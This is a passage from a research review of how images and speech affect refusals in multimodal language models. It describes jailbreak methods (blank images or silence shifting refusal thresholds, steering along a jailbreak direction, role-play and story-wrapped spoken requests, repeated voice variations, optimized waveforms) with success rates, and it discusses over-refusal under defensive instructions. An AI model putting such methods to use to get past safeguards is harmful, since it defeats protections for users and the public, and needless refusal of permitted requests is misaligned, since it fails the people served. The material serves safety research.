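
The contents of the image made little difference. Across the 22 settings, the shift from a single everyday photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift from the blank image. In settings with a clear shift, changing the size or number of blank images never reversed its direction. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 of these settings with neutral filler text as long as the image. In 11 of them, the text did not reproduce the effect. In the other four, it had about as much effect as the image or more, so the cause there may simply be a longer input.

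These results don't fit either explanation, that the model misses the harm or that it recognizes the harm and answers anyway. Both explanations concern how a model responds to harmful content, but a blank image has no content and also affects responses to harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues could not explain why some models become stricter and others looser. The direction can change with the reasoning mode even within one model, as InternVL3.5-8B became looser with reasoning off and slightly stricter with it on.

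The practical danger may also be smaller than it appears from the refusal rates, because Zhang and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal without checking whether it contained anything harmful. The drop in refusals is therefore an upper limit on what an attacker gains.

### Where the image acts

A language model processes its input from left to right, so its internal state at one position cannot depend on anything later. If an image follows the request, the model processes the request exactly as it would without the image. Zhang and colleagues put the image after the request in 19 settings, and the threshold still moved clearly in 14 of them. An image can therefore change refusals without changing how the model first reads the request.

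They then tested whether the effect travels through attention, which lets a model use earlier positions when it processes later ones. They left the blank image in place but blocked later positions from attending to it. In MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off, the image had lowered refusals of harmful requests from 93.9% to 67.9%, and the block raised them to 96.0%. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image had raised refusals of harmless requests from 46% to 82%, and the block lowered them to 55%. The block undid part of the shift in two versions of LLaVA and had no clear effect in Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct.

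A further test used the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal state when it refuses and when it complies. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, compute it from text as

r = m(refused) − m(answered).

Here m(refused) is the model's average state just before it responds to harmful requests that it refuses, and the other average is the same measure for harmless requests that it answers. Projecting a new state onto r gives one number for how strongly the model leans towards refusing.

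Zhang and colleagues measured a signal of this kind in five models. In three of them, the blank image changed the signal before the model had written a word, and the change was in the same direction as the change in refusals. In LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, the change in the signal accounted for 81% of the drop in refusals of harmless requests. In the other two models, Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct and another version of LLaVA, refusals changed but the signal did not, so the text-based signal does not capture all of the effects of images.

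The best causal evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang and colleagues measured the average change that the blank image made to the model's state just before the answer. When they added this change to 100 harmless requests without an image, refusals rose from 44 to 65. When they removed it from requests with the image, refusals fell from 81 to 64. A random change of the same size had no clear effect in either case. The change at this one position therefore reproduces about half of the image's effect. However, the test covered only one model and only harmless requests.

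### Does the text decide?

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". They gave ten open models 472 harmful requests as text and varied the accompanying image. Five models refused more than 90% of the requests regardless of the image, and the refusal rates of most others changed little. Zhang and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect.

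The two teams' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Both tested Qwen3-VL-8B and found that a blank image raised refusals of harmful requests by nearly the same amount, from 97.0% to 98.5% for Li and colleagues and from 96.9% to 98.5% for Zhang and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues also found that refusals of harmless requests that sound risky rose from 50.3% to 77.6%. Li and colleagues could not have seen this increase because they used harmless questions that almost no model would refuse.

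They had also selected harmful requests that models consistently refuse in text. When the refusal rate is close to 100%, even a substantial shift in the threshold barely changes it. If the threshold rises by 0.5 and sensitivity stays the same, a refusal rate of 97% falls to about 92%, while a rate of 50% falls to 31%. This may also explain why a harmless photograph made so little difference in Chen and colleagues' tests, where GPT-4o already refused nearly every typed request.

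Li and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for many models when a typed request is plainly harmful, but it is too broad as a general claim about refusal. It also depends on which models are tested. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, which they did not test, refused 93.9% of Zhang and colleagues' harmful requests in text but only 69.6% with a blank image.

### When the harmful words stay in the text

Blank images can weaken refusals, but they do not show what happens when a picture related to the request gets past a refusal. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, studied such cases in three older models with up to 19 billion parameters. They kept the harmful request in the typed text and added pictures of its subject, its key words or both. Keeping the request in the text avoids a problem with earlier studies, which removed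 the harm from the text and concluded that models failed to perceive it. Fraud or a breach of privacy, unlike a weapon, is hard to recognize from a picture alone.

They argue that the models recognized the harm but failed to refuse. Inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmful requests the model refused, harmful requests it answered, and harmless inputs formed three distinct groups. Simple classifiers applied to the model's middle and later layers could tell these groups apart almost perfectly. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about danger, illegality or ethics.

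The warnings are the most direct sign that a model recognizes the harm, although it may also add them routinely. The internal groups are weaker evidence, because a classifier may separate harmful inputs from harmless ones by subject or style. Even if the classifier does detect harm, the model may not use that information when deciding whether to answer.

Wei, Li and colleagues then looked for the change that leads from refusal to an answer. They defined a jailbreak direction as

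j = [m(harmful, answered) − m(harmful, refused)] / length,

where the division by length makes j a vector of length 1. If h(text, image) is the state with the image and h(text) the state without it, then

s = [h(text, image) − h(text)] · j

measures how far the image pushes the model towards answering. In the middle and later layers, this push was larger for requests that the models answered than for those they refused, and close to zero for harmless inputs.

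Changing the states along j also changed the models' behavior. Shifting LLaVA's states in this direction turned between 68% and 80% of its refusals into harmful answers. When the researchers removed the shift caused by the image, the attack success rate fell from 84.9% to 12.4% on one set of requests that had both a picture and written key words attached. The model's scores on three tests of ordinary ability hardly changed.

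This shows that j controls refusal in these models, but not that the models recognized the harm. Because j was constructed to run between refused and answered requests, moving a state backwards along it should restore refusals whatever caused the failure. The harmless inputs also don't rule out a general shift in the threshold. Most were ordinary questions about pictures, which a model would answer even with a much lower threshold. Harmless requests that sound risky, like those Zhang and colleagues used, would have been a better test.

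The picture's content mattered in this study. When the researchers reduced the visual noise covering the pictures, making the harmful subject clearer, the push along j and the attack success rate both rose. Both also rose when the picture matched the request more closely. Even a blank image raised LLaVA's attack success rate by about 28 percentage points on one set of requests, so the presence of an image and its content may contribute separately.

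The same correction also reduced the success rate of a gradient-based version of HADES on LLaVA from 76.1% to 11.3%, even though j was computed from ordinary pictures and written words. Optimized and unoptimized images may therefore overcome refusals through a similar internal change. But HADES images also contain harmful content, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of optimization.

### Do refusals learned from text reach pictures?

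D'Incà and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction computed from text also distinguishes harmful pictures from harmless ones, which it should not do if safety training on text had no bearing on pictures. They asked models to describe safe and unsafe pictures, measured how far each picture moved the model's state along that direction, and then amplified the movement. In most layers of the three models they first examined, this made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones. It could also make a model refuse almost everything. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the amplified model refused 96.4% of the safe pictures.

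The cause was a component that all images share. Let h be the state that a picture produces, r̂ the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and m the average state for plain images in random colors. Then

h · r̂ = m · r̂ + (h − m) · r̂.

The first term on the right is the same for every picture. When it is large, all pictures seem to warrant refusal, and differences between them are hard to detect. D'Incà and colleagues subtracted m, a step called centering, and amplified only what remained. Unsafe pictures then pushed the model towards refusing, and safe ones towards answering. The table gives refusal rates in percent before and after this intervention. The videos came with harmless-looking typed requests.

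| Model | Unsafe pictures, before | Unsafe pictures, after | Safe pictures, after | Unsafe videos, before | Unsafe videos, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 28.8 | 69.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 28.8 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 26.2 | 78.2 |

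Before the intervention, no model refused more than 0.5% of the safe pictures. Without centering, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe pictures and 97.1% of the unsafe ones.

The intervention used no examples of harmful pictures or videos, so it could separate them from safe ones only because the models already represented some relevant difference, along a direction found using text. This is good evidence that the models can recognize harm without refusing, and evidence against the view that nothing learned from text carries over to pictures and videos. InternVL3.5's small gain on videos suggests that the carry-over can be weak.

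The low refusal rates before the intervention are less alarming than they look, because asking for a description of a violent picture is not necessarily harmful, and a model may reasonably comply even if it recognizes the violence. D'Incà and colleagues also counted refusals by matching stock phrases, which can miss an answer that declines in other words. The intervention lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on a test of university-level questions from 50.8% to 38.2%.

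The component that all images share may help explain the effect of a blank image. If any image moves a model along its refusal direction, the model will be more likely to refuse whatever the user typed. That would fit Gemma 3 and the Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL, which refused more often with a blank image in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but not Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which refused less often. InternVL3.5-8B also fits poorly. Without centering, the intervention made it refuse 63.9% of safe pictures, yet a blank image made it less likely to refuse typed requests when its reasoning was off.

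Li and colleagues searched about a million neurons, each a single number in the model's internal calculations, for those that produce refusals. They first picked out neurons that were active when the model refused harmful text. To test a candidate, they replaced its value with its average on safe requests and checked whether a refusal became less likely. They then silenced the neurons they had found and repeated the search, because other neurons can cause refusals once the first ones are silenced.

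A search based on text identified between 48 and 130 neurons per model. Silencing them reduced refusals of typed harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average across the image conditions, and by about 20 points when the typed question was neutral and only the picture was harmful. Models therefore refuse harmful pictures partly with the same neurons that they use to refuse harmful text. A similar search based on pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and silencing those had no consistent effect on new pictures.

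Li and colleagues infer that text refusals are concentrated in a few places and visual refusals are spread out. In a second analysis supporting this, removing five directions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced nearly all the measured effect on text refusals, while the effect on visual refusals kept growing up to 50 directions. But removing as many as 100 text directions lowered refusals by only seven points, compared with three for random directions, which is weak evidence about where text refusals are located. Silencing the neurons gives stronger evidence, although in some models it mainly removed stock refusal phrases and had less effect on whether the model refused.

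The tests with a neutral question also suggest that the models missed some of the harm. The models refused between 10.4% and 93.4% of requests when a picture showed the harmful activity, and between 61.7% and 100% when the picture contained the request in writing. For InternVL3.5-8B, the rates were 57.8% and 89.2%. The models may not have recognized the activity in some pictures, or may not have recognized that it was harmful. Or they may have recognized the harm, but more weakly in a scene than in words, so these rates do not prove that they missed it.

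### When only the picture reveals the harm

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 53.3% of the time when only the picture revealed the harm in a request, compared with 98.3% when the text stated it. The researchers read 200 of the model's failures and found that 37% of the answers ignored the dangerous part of the picture. In one case, a user asked how to communicate clearly under pressure, and the model gave general advice without mentioning that the woman in the picture was pointing a gun at someone.

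In the other 63%, the model responded to the dangerous element but did not treat it as a reason for concern. For example, it identified one object as a firearm and then gave advice about changing its parts. The model clearly saw the object in these cases, but it may not have registered the harm, because recognizing a firearm is different from recognizing that a request is harmful. The 37% are uncertain too, since a model can notice a gun and consider it irrelevant to the question.

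Xiao and colleagues also measured attention in the layers where refusal is most visible. When the models refused harmful text, the harmful words received 16.23% of the attention on the text. When the models failed on harmful pictures, the harmful parts received 2.98% of the attention on the picture. The researchers concluded that the models attended too little to the danger.

The two percentages have different denominators, so they do not show that harmful words got more than five times as much attention as harmful parts of pictures. Suppose a request has 20 words, one of them harmful, and a picture fills 770 positions, 23 of which show a weapon. If the model attended equally to every position, the harmful word would receive 5% of the attention to the text and the weapon 3% of the attention to the picture. A share of 2.98% could be low, normal or high, depending on how much of the picture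 shows the danger. The comparison is also between text the model refused and pictures it failed to refuse, so it cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the outcome.

In a more informative test, they took 300 pictures and made the same request about each in explicitly harmful words and in neutral ones. In both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions produced similar states along an axis meant to capture the request's meaning, but the explicit version leaned much more towards refusal. This suggests that the models interpreted both versions similarly and that explicit words were better at triggering a refusal. But one axis cannot capture everything a request means, and the models may have recognized the topic of the neutral version without recognizing the harm.

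The best evidence that models register the harm comes from adding a fixed vector to their internal states. Xiao and colleagues started from the difference between the models' states on harmful text they refused and on picture requests they failed to refuse. They then adjusted the vector using 300 risky and 217 harmless examples, without changing the models' weights. On a test in which text and picture are harmful only in combination, unsafe responses fell from 46.7% to 19.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 68.9% to 23.4% for Gemma-3-12B. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9% for Qwen and from 33.7% to 61.0% for Gemma, so the models were not just refusing more of everything.

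The added vector was the same for every input, so it carried no information about any particular picture. The information needed to respond differently to risky and harmless pictures must already have been inside the model. But the model may not have judged the requests harmful until the vector led it to do so. Having the information but not using it falls between missing the harm and recognizing it without refusing.

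### When the request is disguised

Azulay and colleagues report preliminary internal results for attacks that replace a harmful object or word in a picture with a harmless one. To see whether the harmful meaning survived the swap, they asked Qwen3-VL-8B to name the replaced object in one word. They then read each intermediate layer as if it were the last, which shows which words score highest at that stage. Words for the original, dangerous object scored high in the later layers that deal with meaning, while words for the harmless substitute dropped and recovered only in the final layer. The model had evidently inferred the dangerous object from its surroundings.

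Azulay and colleagues measured how closely the internal state of the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, just before it answered, matched the refusal direction. The match was strongest for harmful text, weaker for openly harmful pictures and much weaker for pictures that used a replacement to hide the harmful meaning. They suggest that the model does work out the hidden meaning, but too late for its refusal mechanism to respond.

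The two measurements come from different models and different tasks, so they do not show both steps happening in the same failure. A model can also identify the bomb that a picture implies without registering that the user wants help with one. The text version of the attack also weakened the refusal signal in Qwen3-VL-32B, so that model seems to have trouble with implied harm in general, whether in pictures or text.

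## Do refusals learned in text carry over to speech?

Speech allows a cleaner comparison with text than pictures do, because a person can read a typed request aloud without changing a word. The typed request then serves as a matched control.

If speech jailbreaks result from safety training failing to generalize, text refusals should still work in a cascade, where the language model receives only a transcript, unless the speech recognizer transcribes something important incorrectly. A model that processes sound directly could refuse less often, because it receives vectors that safety training on text may not have covered. If speech jailbreaks result from ordinary adversarial vulnerability, plain speech should be about as safe as text in both kinds of system, and the danger comes from recordings that an attacker finds by search. Such a search should work well on a model that processes sound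 directly, but in a cascade it gives the attacker little advantage over typing, because the recording can only influence the transcript.

Direct models can behave much like cascades. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared direct models with cascades built on the same language models. When sorting news stories into four topics, the direct model Ultravox agreed with its cascade almost perfectly (0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its cascade less, at 0.54 to 0.85 on three tasks. Billa found something close to a transcript inside both direct models, which they relied on for the tasks. None of the tasks involved safety, but a model that turns speech into text internally should be able to apply the refusals it learned in text.

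### The same requests, typed and spoken

*VoxSafeBench* contains 8,708 plainly harmful requests in English and Chinese. The models received each request as text, as clear synthesized speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused.

| Model | English text | English, clear speech | English, varied speech | Chinese text | Chinese, clear speech | Chinese, varied speech |
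|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | not tested | 97.0 | 97.3 | not tested | 97.2 | 94.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 91.0 |

No model's refusal rate fell by more than 1.6 percentage points from text to clear speech, and Gemini-3-Pro refused English requests more often when they were spoken. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that refusals generally fail to carry over to new formats.

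In the same tests, though, one safeguard was weaker in speech for two models. The researchers asked models to repeat, format, check or save credentials such as passwords and account numbers. Gemini-3-Pro disclosed the credential in 23.9% of cases when the request was typed and 77.7% when it was spoken clearly. For Gemini-3-Flash, the rate rose from 68.5% to 89.8%, while the other models disclosed credentials slightly less often in speech than in text. So a model can still refuse plainly harmful requests in speech but lose a narrower safeguard, even when the wording is the same, which is consistent with mismatched generalization.

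Other comparisons found larger gaps, but the size depends on what they counted. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 mostly older models on 246 harmful requests. The average success rate was 17.0% in text and 21.5% in speech, but models differed in both directions. LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 were less safe in speech, which Peng and colleagues attributed to too little safety training on audio. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM were much less safe in text, apparently because they handled audio badly.

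Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, sent 100 plain requests to five models in text and speech. The models refused less often in speech, but their answers were barely more harmful. The share of responses without a stock refusal phrase rose from 10% in text to 26% in speech, while a score from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing a harmful answer is rose only from 0.04 to 0.05.

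The strongest evidence of a gap comes from recorded human voices. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on requests that volunteers recorded in five languages. The spoken version paired a recording of the harmful part with a short typed follow-up question. Another version paired a fully typed request with a recording of silence or background noise. After adjusting for model, language and type of request, the odds of a harmful or borderline answer were about 2.6 times as high for speech as for text alone. Attaching six seconds of silence to the typed request already raised the odds to about 1.7 times those for text alone.

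Silence therefore accounts for a little over half of the difference in log odds between text and speech. Savoldi and colleagues found this effect of added audio mainly in open models. It resembles the effect of a blank image and is just as hard to fit to either explanation.

Differences in the requests and the models tested could explain why *RedVox* found a gap where *VoxSafeBench* found almost none. Nearly a third of the *RedVox* requests concern stereotypes. Models often give borderline answers to these requests, so a small change in the refusal threshold affects them more. *RedVox* also found that Voxtral and Phi-4-Multimodal became much less safe when audio was present, but *VoxSafeBench* did not test either model. Both studies tested Qwen3-Omni, and neither found that audio consistently made it less safe. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026)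 likewise reports that Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to audio than to text, while Qwen2 tended to do the opposite, although the differences were small.

### How much is mishearing?

A model that mishears a request may fail to refuse it, but its answer will usually be harmless because it addresses something else. Mishearing could explain why Chen, Yu and colleagues found fewer refusals but almost no increase in harmful content. Evasive answers that lack a stock refusal phrase would produce the same result.

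Savoldi and colleagues counted these cases separately as "safe by accident". They made up 9.9% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, the safest model in the test. Leaving them out raises its rate of fully harmful answers only from 1.1% to 1.2%, so mishearing hid few failures here. Mishearing also can't explain the effect of silence, because the harmful words were typed.

Mishearing probably matters more outside the laboratory. *VoxSafeBench* discarded any clip in which a speech recognizer got more than 5% of the words wrong, so its results hold for speech that is easy to understand. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) did not test safety, but it found that a cascade that had answered every question about stated facts correctly on an easier test fell to 72.3% on a harder one, where the recognizer turned "Monterey" into "Ontario". The paper attributes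 the perfect score to the easier test's synthesized speech, which is easier to transcribe.

Noise also affects the two designs differently. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Billa's best cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the direct models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of the tasks. If a study counts refusals rather than harmful answers, a direct model could look less safe than a cascade in a noisy room only because noise impairs its comprehension more.

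### How a text refusal reaches speech

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested whether a model refuses speech by the same internal route as text. They used 588 harmful spoken requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject, and measured how strongly a model leaned towards refusing from the scores it gave to possible first words:

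G = log Σ exp(z_refuse) − log Σ exp(z_comply).

z_refuse stands for the scores of words that typically open a refusal, and z_comply for the scores of words that open a compliant answer. Each sum covers only its own list of words. A positive G means the model leans towards refusing.

Foo and Lee computed the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in Qwen2.5-Omni's internal states, then removed it. Removing it at a middle layer of the language model lowered G from 6.85 to −0.25 and turned 75% of the model's refusals into harmful answers. Removing the corresponding direction at the projector lowered G by only 0.013. When the model processed speech, removing a direction computed from typed requests alone had 99% of the effect of removing the one computed from speech. Qwen2.5-Omni therefore seems to refuse spoken requests largely through what its language model learned from text.

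The result has limits. The harmless requests came from templates, and when Foo and Lee used more natural ones to compute the direction, the drop in G shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. In DeSTA2.5, another of the five models they studied, a similar drop in G turned no refusals into harmful answers. Refusals learned in text also don't always carry over to speech. The five models refused between 60% and 100% of the harmful spoken requests, and Foo and Lee excluded a sixth, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost none.

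Chen, Yu and colleagues give a condition under which behavior must carry over. Suppose that spoken and typed versions of the same requests produce internal states with distributions P(speech) and P(text), and that the model writes its answer from those states. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is less than δ, then for any kind of answer U,

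|Pr(U given speech) − Pr(U given text)| ≤ √(δ/2).

If U is the set of refusals, a small δ means that refusals carry over. The same is true of a jailbreak if U is the set of harmful answers to it, and this is the "alignment curse" of the title. When δ reaches 2, the bound is 1 and rules nothing out.

They estimated the divergence for three text jailbreaks they had converted to speech for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. For a jailbreak based on persuasion, the divergence was 0.02, which allows a difference of at most 0.10, and the average harmfulness score fell from 0.84 in text to 0.75 in speech. For a jailbreak that another language model had developed automatically, the divergence was 0.22, the bound was 0.33, and the score fell from 0.88 to 0.63. For a jailbreak that relied on text formatting, which is hard to convey by voice, the divergence was 3.33, the bound allowed any difference, and the score fell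 from 0.62 to 0.36. These comparisons are loose because the scores are not probabilities and the divergences are estimates, but they fit the idea that jailbreaks and refusals pass from text to speech in the same way.

Whether text jailbreaks also work in speech matters for voice assistants that accept no typing. Chen, Yu and colleagues developed jailbreaks on Qwen3-Omni, converted them to speech and played them to four other models. The persuasion attack scored 0.71 on average without relying on any weakness specific to sound.

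### Harm that only the sound reveals

Refusals carry over much less well when the voice or background makes a request risky, rather than the words. In a second set of *VoxSafeBench* tests, a child asks how to use a power drill, an angry speaker asks how to use a newly sharpened knife, or someone slurring their words asks for driving directions home. The words alone are harmless. The researchers counted a response as safe only if it mentioned the child, the anger or the slurring and then either warned the user or declined.

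Gemini-3-Pro responded appropriately to 39.5% of requests in a child's voice, 16.3% in an angry voice and 76.1% in a slurred voice. The figures for GPT-4o-Audio were 0%, 0% and 2.7%. When a sentence such as "The speaker is a child" was added to the typed request, the safest of three text models responded appropriately in 92.5%, 88.8% and 100% of cases. The comparison favors text, since the added sentence states the relevant cue outright and not all the text models were tested on audio. Poor voice synthesis is unlikely to explain the lower audio scores, because replacing the synthetic voices with human ones changed no average by more than 3.2 points.

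Some models detected a cue in the audio but did not act on it. When asked directly, GPT-4o-Audio detected other people talking in the background 57.5% of the time. But when a user raised a private matter within earshot of others, only 8.3% of its answers took those people into account. Gemini-3-Pro scored above 90% on both, so a model that processes sound can avoid this failure.

Models also make the opposite error and refuse harmless recordings. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests recordings that sound harmful but are harmless in context. Models refused fewer of them when a written description of the background came with the recording, which suggests that they had trouble using the sounds. These tests support the generalization explanation better than plain speech does. They suggest that safety training has taught models to respond much more to the words they hear than to anything else in a recording,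 although they do not strictly involve cross-modal jailbreaks, because the words are harmless when typed without the cue.

### Accent, language and tone

The evidence on accents is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that accents other than American English tended to raise the success rate of jailbreaks. In *VoxSafeBench*, varied English speech produced almost the same refusal rates as clear speech, but the benchmark's intelligibility filter removed 9.2% of African English clips and 6.8% of Indian English ones, which may have hidden part of the problem. Savoldi and colleagues compared native and non-native English speakers and found negligible or statistically insignificant differences in five of eight models. The largest difference was in GPT-realtime-2, which more often misunderstood non-native speakers and gave irrelevant but harmless answers.

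Language had a clearer effect. In *RedVox*, 5.1% of answers in English were fully harmful, compared with 10.0% in the other four languages. Part of this difference also exists in text, so it is partly a failure to generalize between languages, not only between formats. The two failures add to each other, since the increase in harmful and borderline answers from text to speech was larger in Italian and German than in English. In Spanish, adding background noise had a particularly strong effect.

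The effect of tone is harder to isolate. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) tested jailbreaks that wrap a request in a story. Speaking the story instead of typing it raised the success rate on OpenAI's models by about ten percentage points. It also raised the rate on more than half of the subjects with Gemini, but Qwen2.5-Omni was more vulnerable to the typed version. Speech helped most on subjects such as social engineering and misinformation, where persuasive delivery might matter. Because the effect reversed on Qwen2.5-Omni, these results are weak evidence that speech itself gets past refusals.

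### Repeated random variation

An attacker can also record the same request in many ways until one works. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested this alongside other attacks under one protocol, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests and ten open models. One version of the attack used 20 recordings of each request that varied in language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. Another used 20 versions of a single recording, with changes such as a different pitch, added noise or an echo. An attack counted as successful if any of the 20 worked. The table gives average attack success rates in percent, and the last row gives over-refusal without an attack.

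| Attack | No defense | Separate audio filter | Defensive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain spoken request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Spoken text jailbreak | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| 20 variations of voice and language | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| 20 changes to the signal | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Over-refusal | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

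The 7.1% and 45.8% figures are based on different numbers of tries, so the rise is weaker evidence than it seems that refusals depend on the voice. If each try had an independent 7.1% chance of success, 77% of requests would succeed at least once in 20 tries. An average chance of about 3% per try would be enough to reach 45.8%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so these calculations do not give the true rate for a single recording, but they show that the reported figures are compatible with each varied recording being no more likely to succeed than the plain one.

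Knowing each variation's success rate on a single try would help, as would sending the unchanged recording 20 times. The second test would show how much of the success comes from randomness in the models' answers and how much from the variations.

The variations of voice also changed the wording. Feng and colleagues translated the requests into ten languages, and only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English. *RedVox* found weaker refusals outside English even in typed requests, so some of the 45.8% may have little to do with sound. The changes to the signal are a better test of sound alone because they kept the English words, and they reached half that rate.

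Repeated variation is best seen as a weak search. The attacker keeps the best of many results, so the measured outcome is closer to a worst case than to an average, but doesn't use failures to guide the next try. More tries help. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 2.0 and DiVA resisted a set of 18 edits to each recording but often failed when the attacker could try 600 edits that were more complex. Because the recordings that succeed are still fairly ordinary speech, each success also exposes a small gap in how evenly refusals cover the ways people talk. The method shows that such gaps exist but gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

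The filter in the table, which screens recordings before they reach the model, stopped nearly all spoken text jailbreaks but almost none of the variations of voice and language. Telling the models to watch for harmful requests cut the success rate of every attack to below 10%, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* also found that safety instructions raised over-refusal, in some cases to 100%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from models becoming more likely to refuse any request.

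### Optimized waveforms

An attacker with a model's weights can use gradients to adjust the sound wave itself, as with the pixels of an image. Feng and colleagues' survey describes such attacks from 2024 onwards, including changes too small to hear, short segments that work when added to many different recordings, and sounds designed to work even when played through a loudspeaker. The optimization explanation predicts such attacks. But Feng and colleagues did not include them in their own tests, so it is unclear how they compare with spoken text jailbreaks on the same models and requests.

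Peng and colleagues report a 96.2% success rate for AdvWave. Although AdvWave can optimize sound waves, the version behind this figure had GPT-4o rewrite the wording of each request over as many as 30 rounds and then converted the text to speech. They chose this version because it did better than the one that uses gradients to optimize the sound. The gradient method may simply have been weak, however, as early searches over text were.

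Turning speech into discrete tokens does not prevent jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues describe an attack that searches for harmful sequences of speech tokens and converts them back into sound. Peng and colleagues suggest that discrete tokens may preserve text refusals better than continuous vectors do, but the models they compared also differed in many other ways, and two of the three that used discrete tokens handled speech poorly. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which discrete tokens may lose sounds that matter for safety, while continuous vectors keep those sounds but give attackers more ways to attack the model.

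### What developers report about voice

Developers could settle part of the question by publishing refusal rates for the same requests in text and speech, but few document any safety tests of their speech models. Savoldi and colleagues read the model cards, technical reports and papers for 38 models that follow spoken instructions, four of them commercial. Only 11 models had a documented safety evaluation that listed the languages covered, and only three of those evaluations included languages other than English.

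The most extensive tests were Microsoft's, which covered speech in eight languages for its Phi-4-Multimodal model and used data the company did not release. In *RedVox*, the same model gave harmful or borderline answers to as many as 44% of requests in one of the input formats. The results may not conflict, since *RedVox* includes stereotypes and counts borderline answers, but outsiders cannot rerun Microsoft's tests to check. Even a high refusal rate for speech would not show whether the model refuses the same requests more often in text.

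## Does safety training on images and audio remove the weakness?

Adding images to safety training should largely close a gap in its coverage, but it should not prevent a new search for optimized images from succeeding. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) tested both predictions on the same models.

The researchers built a training set called VLGuard from 2,000 images, about half of them harmful, such as hateful memes and deceptive advertisements. Each harmful image came with one instruction and a refusal that explained what was wrong. Each harmless image came with two instructions, a harmless one with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal. In one approach, the researchers mixed the resulting 3,000 or so examples into the model's original training data, where they made up 0.3% of the data in LLaVA's final training stage. In the other, they briefly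 trained the finished model further on these examples and 5,000 ordinary ones.

### Pictures of requests after VLGuard

The table shows the percentage of prompts that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered. The last column is for a version trained on the same 5,000 ordinary examples, but with text-only safety examples instead of VLGuard.

| What the model received | Original | VLGuard, extra round | VLGuard, mixed in | Text-only safety data |
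|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep picture of a written request | 90.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.0 |
| Harmful image | 72.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 56.6 |
| Harmful typed request about a harmless image | 87.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 85.1 |
| Harmful typed request, no image | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| The same, with a required agreeable opening | 78.3 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 8.9 |

Training on text-only examples made the model refuse typed harmful requests but left FigStep almost as effective as before, while training on VLGuard stopped both, which is roughly what the generalization explanation predicts. VLGuard contains no FigStep pictures, so the model learned to refuse an attack that was not in its safety training data, although VLGuard's memes and advertisements do contain writing. In a smaller run with 500 images and no examples about privacy, the model also refused every harmful image in that category. For this kind of request,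 at least, safety training generalized better than Slutzky and colleagues' work on agents might suggest.

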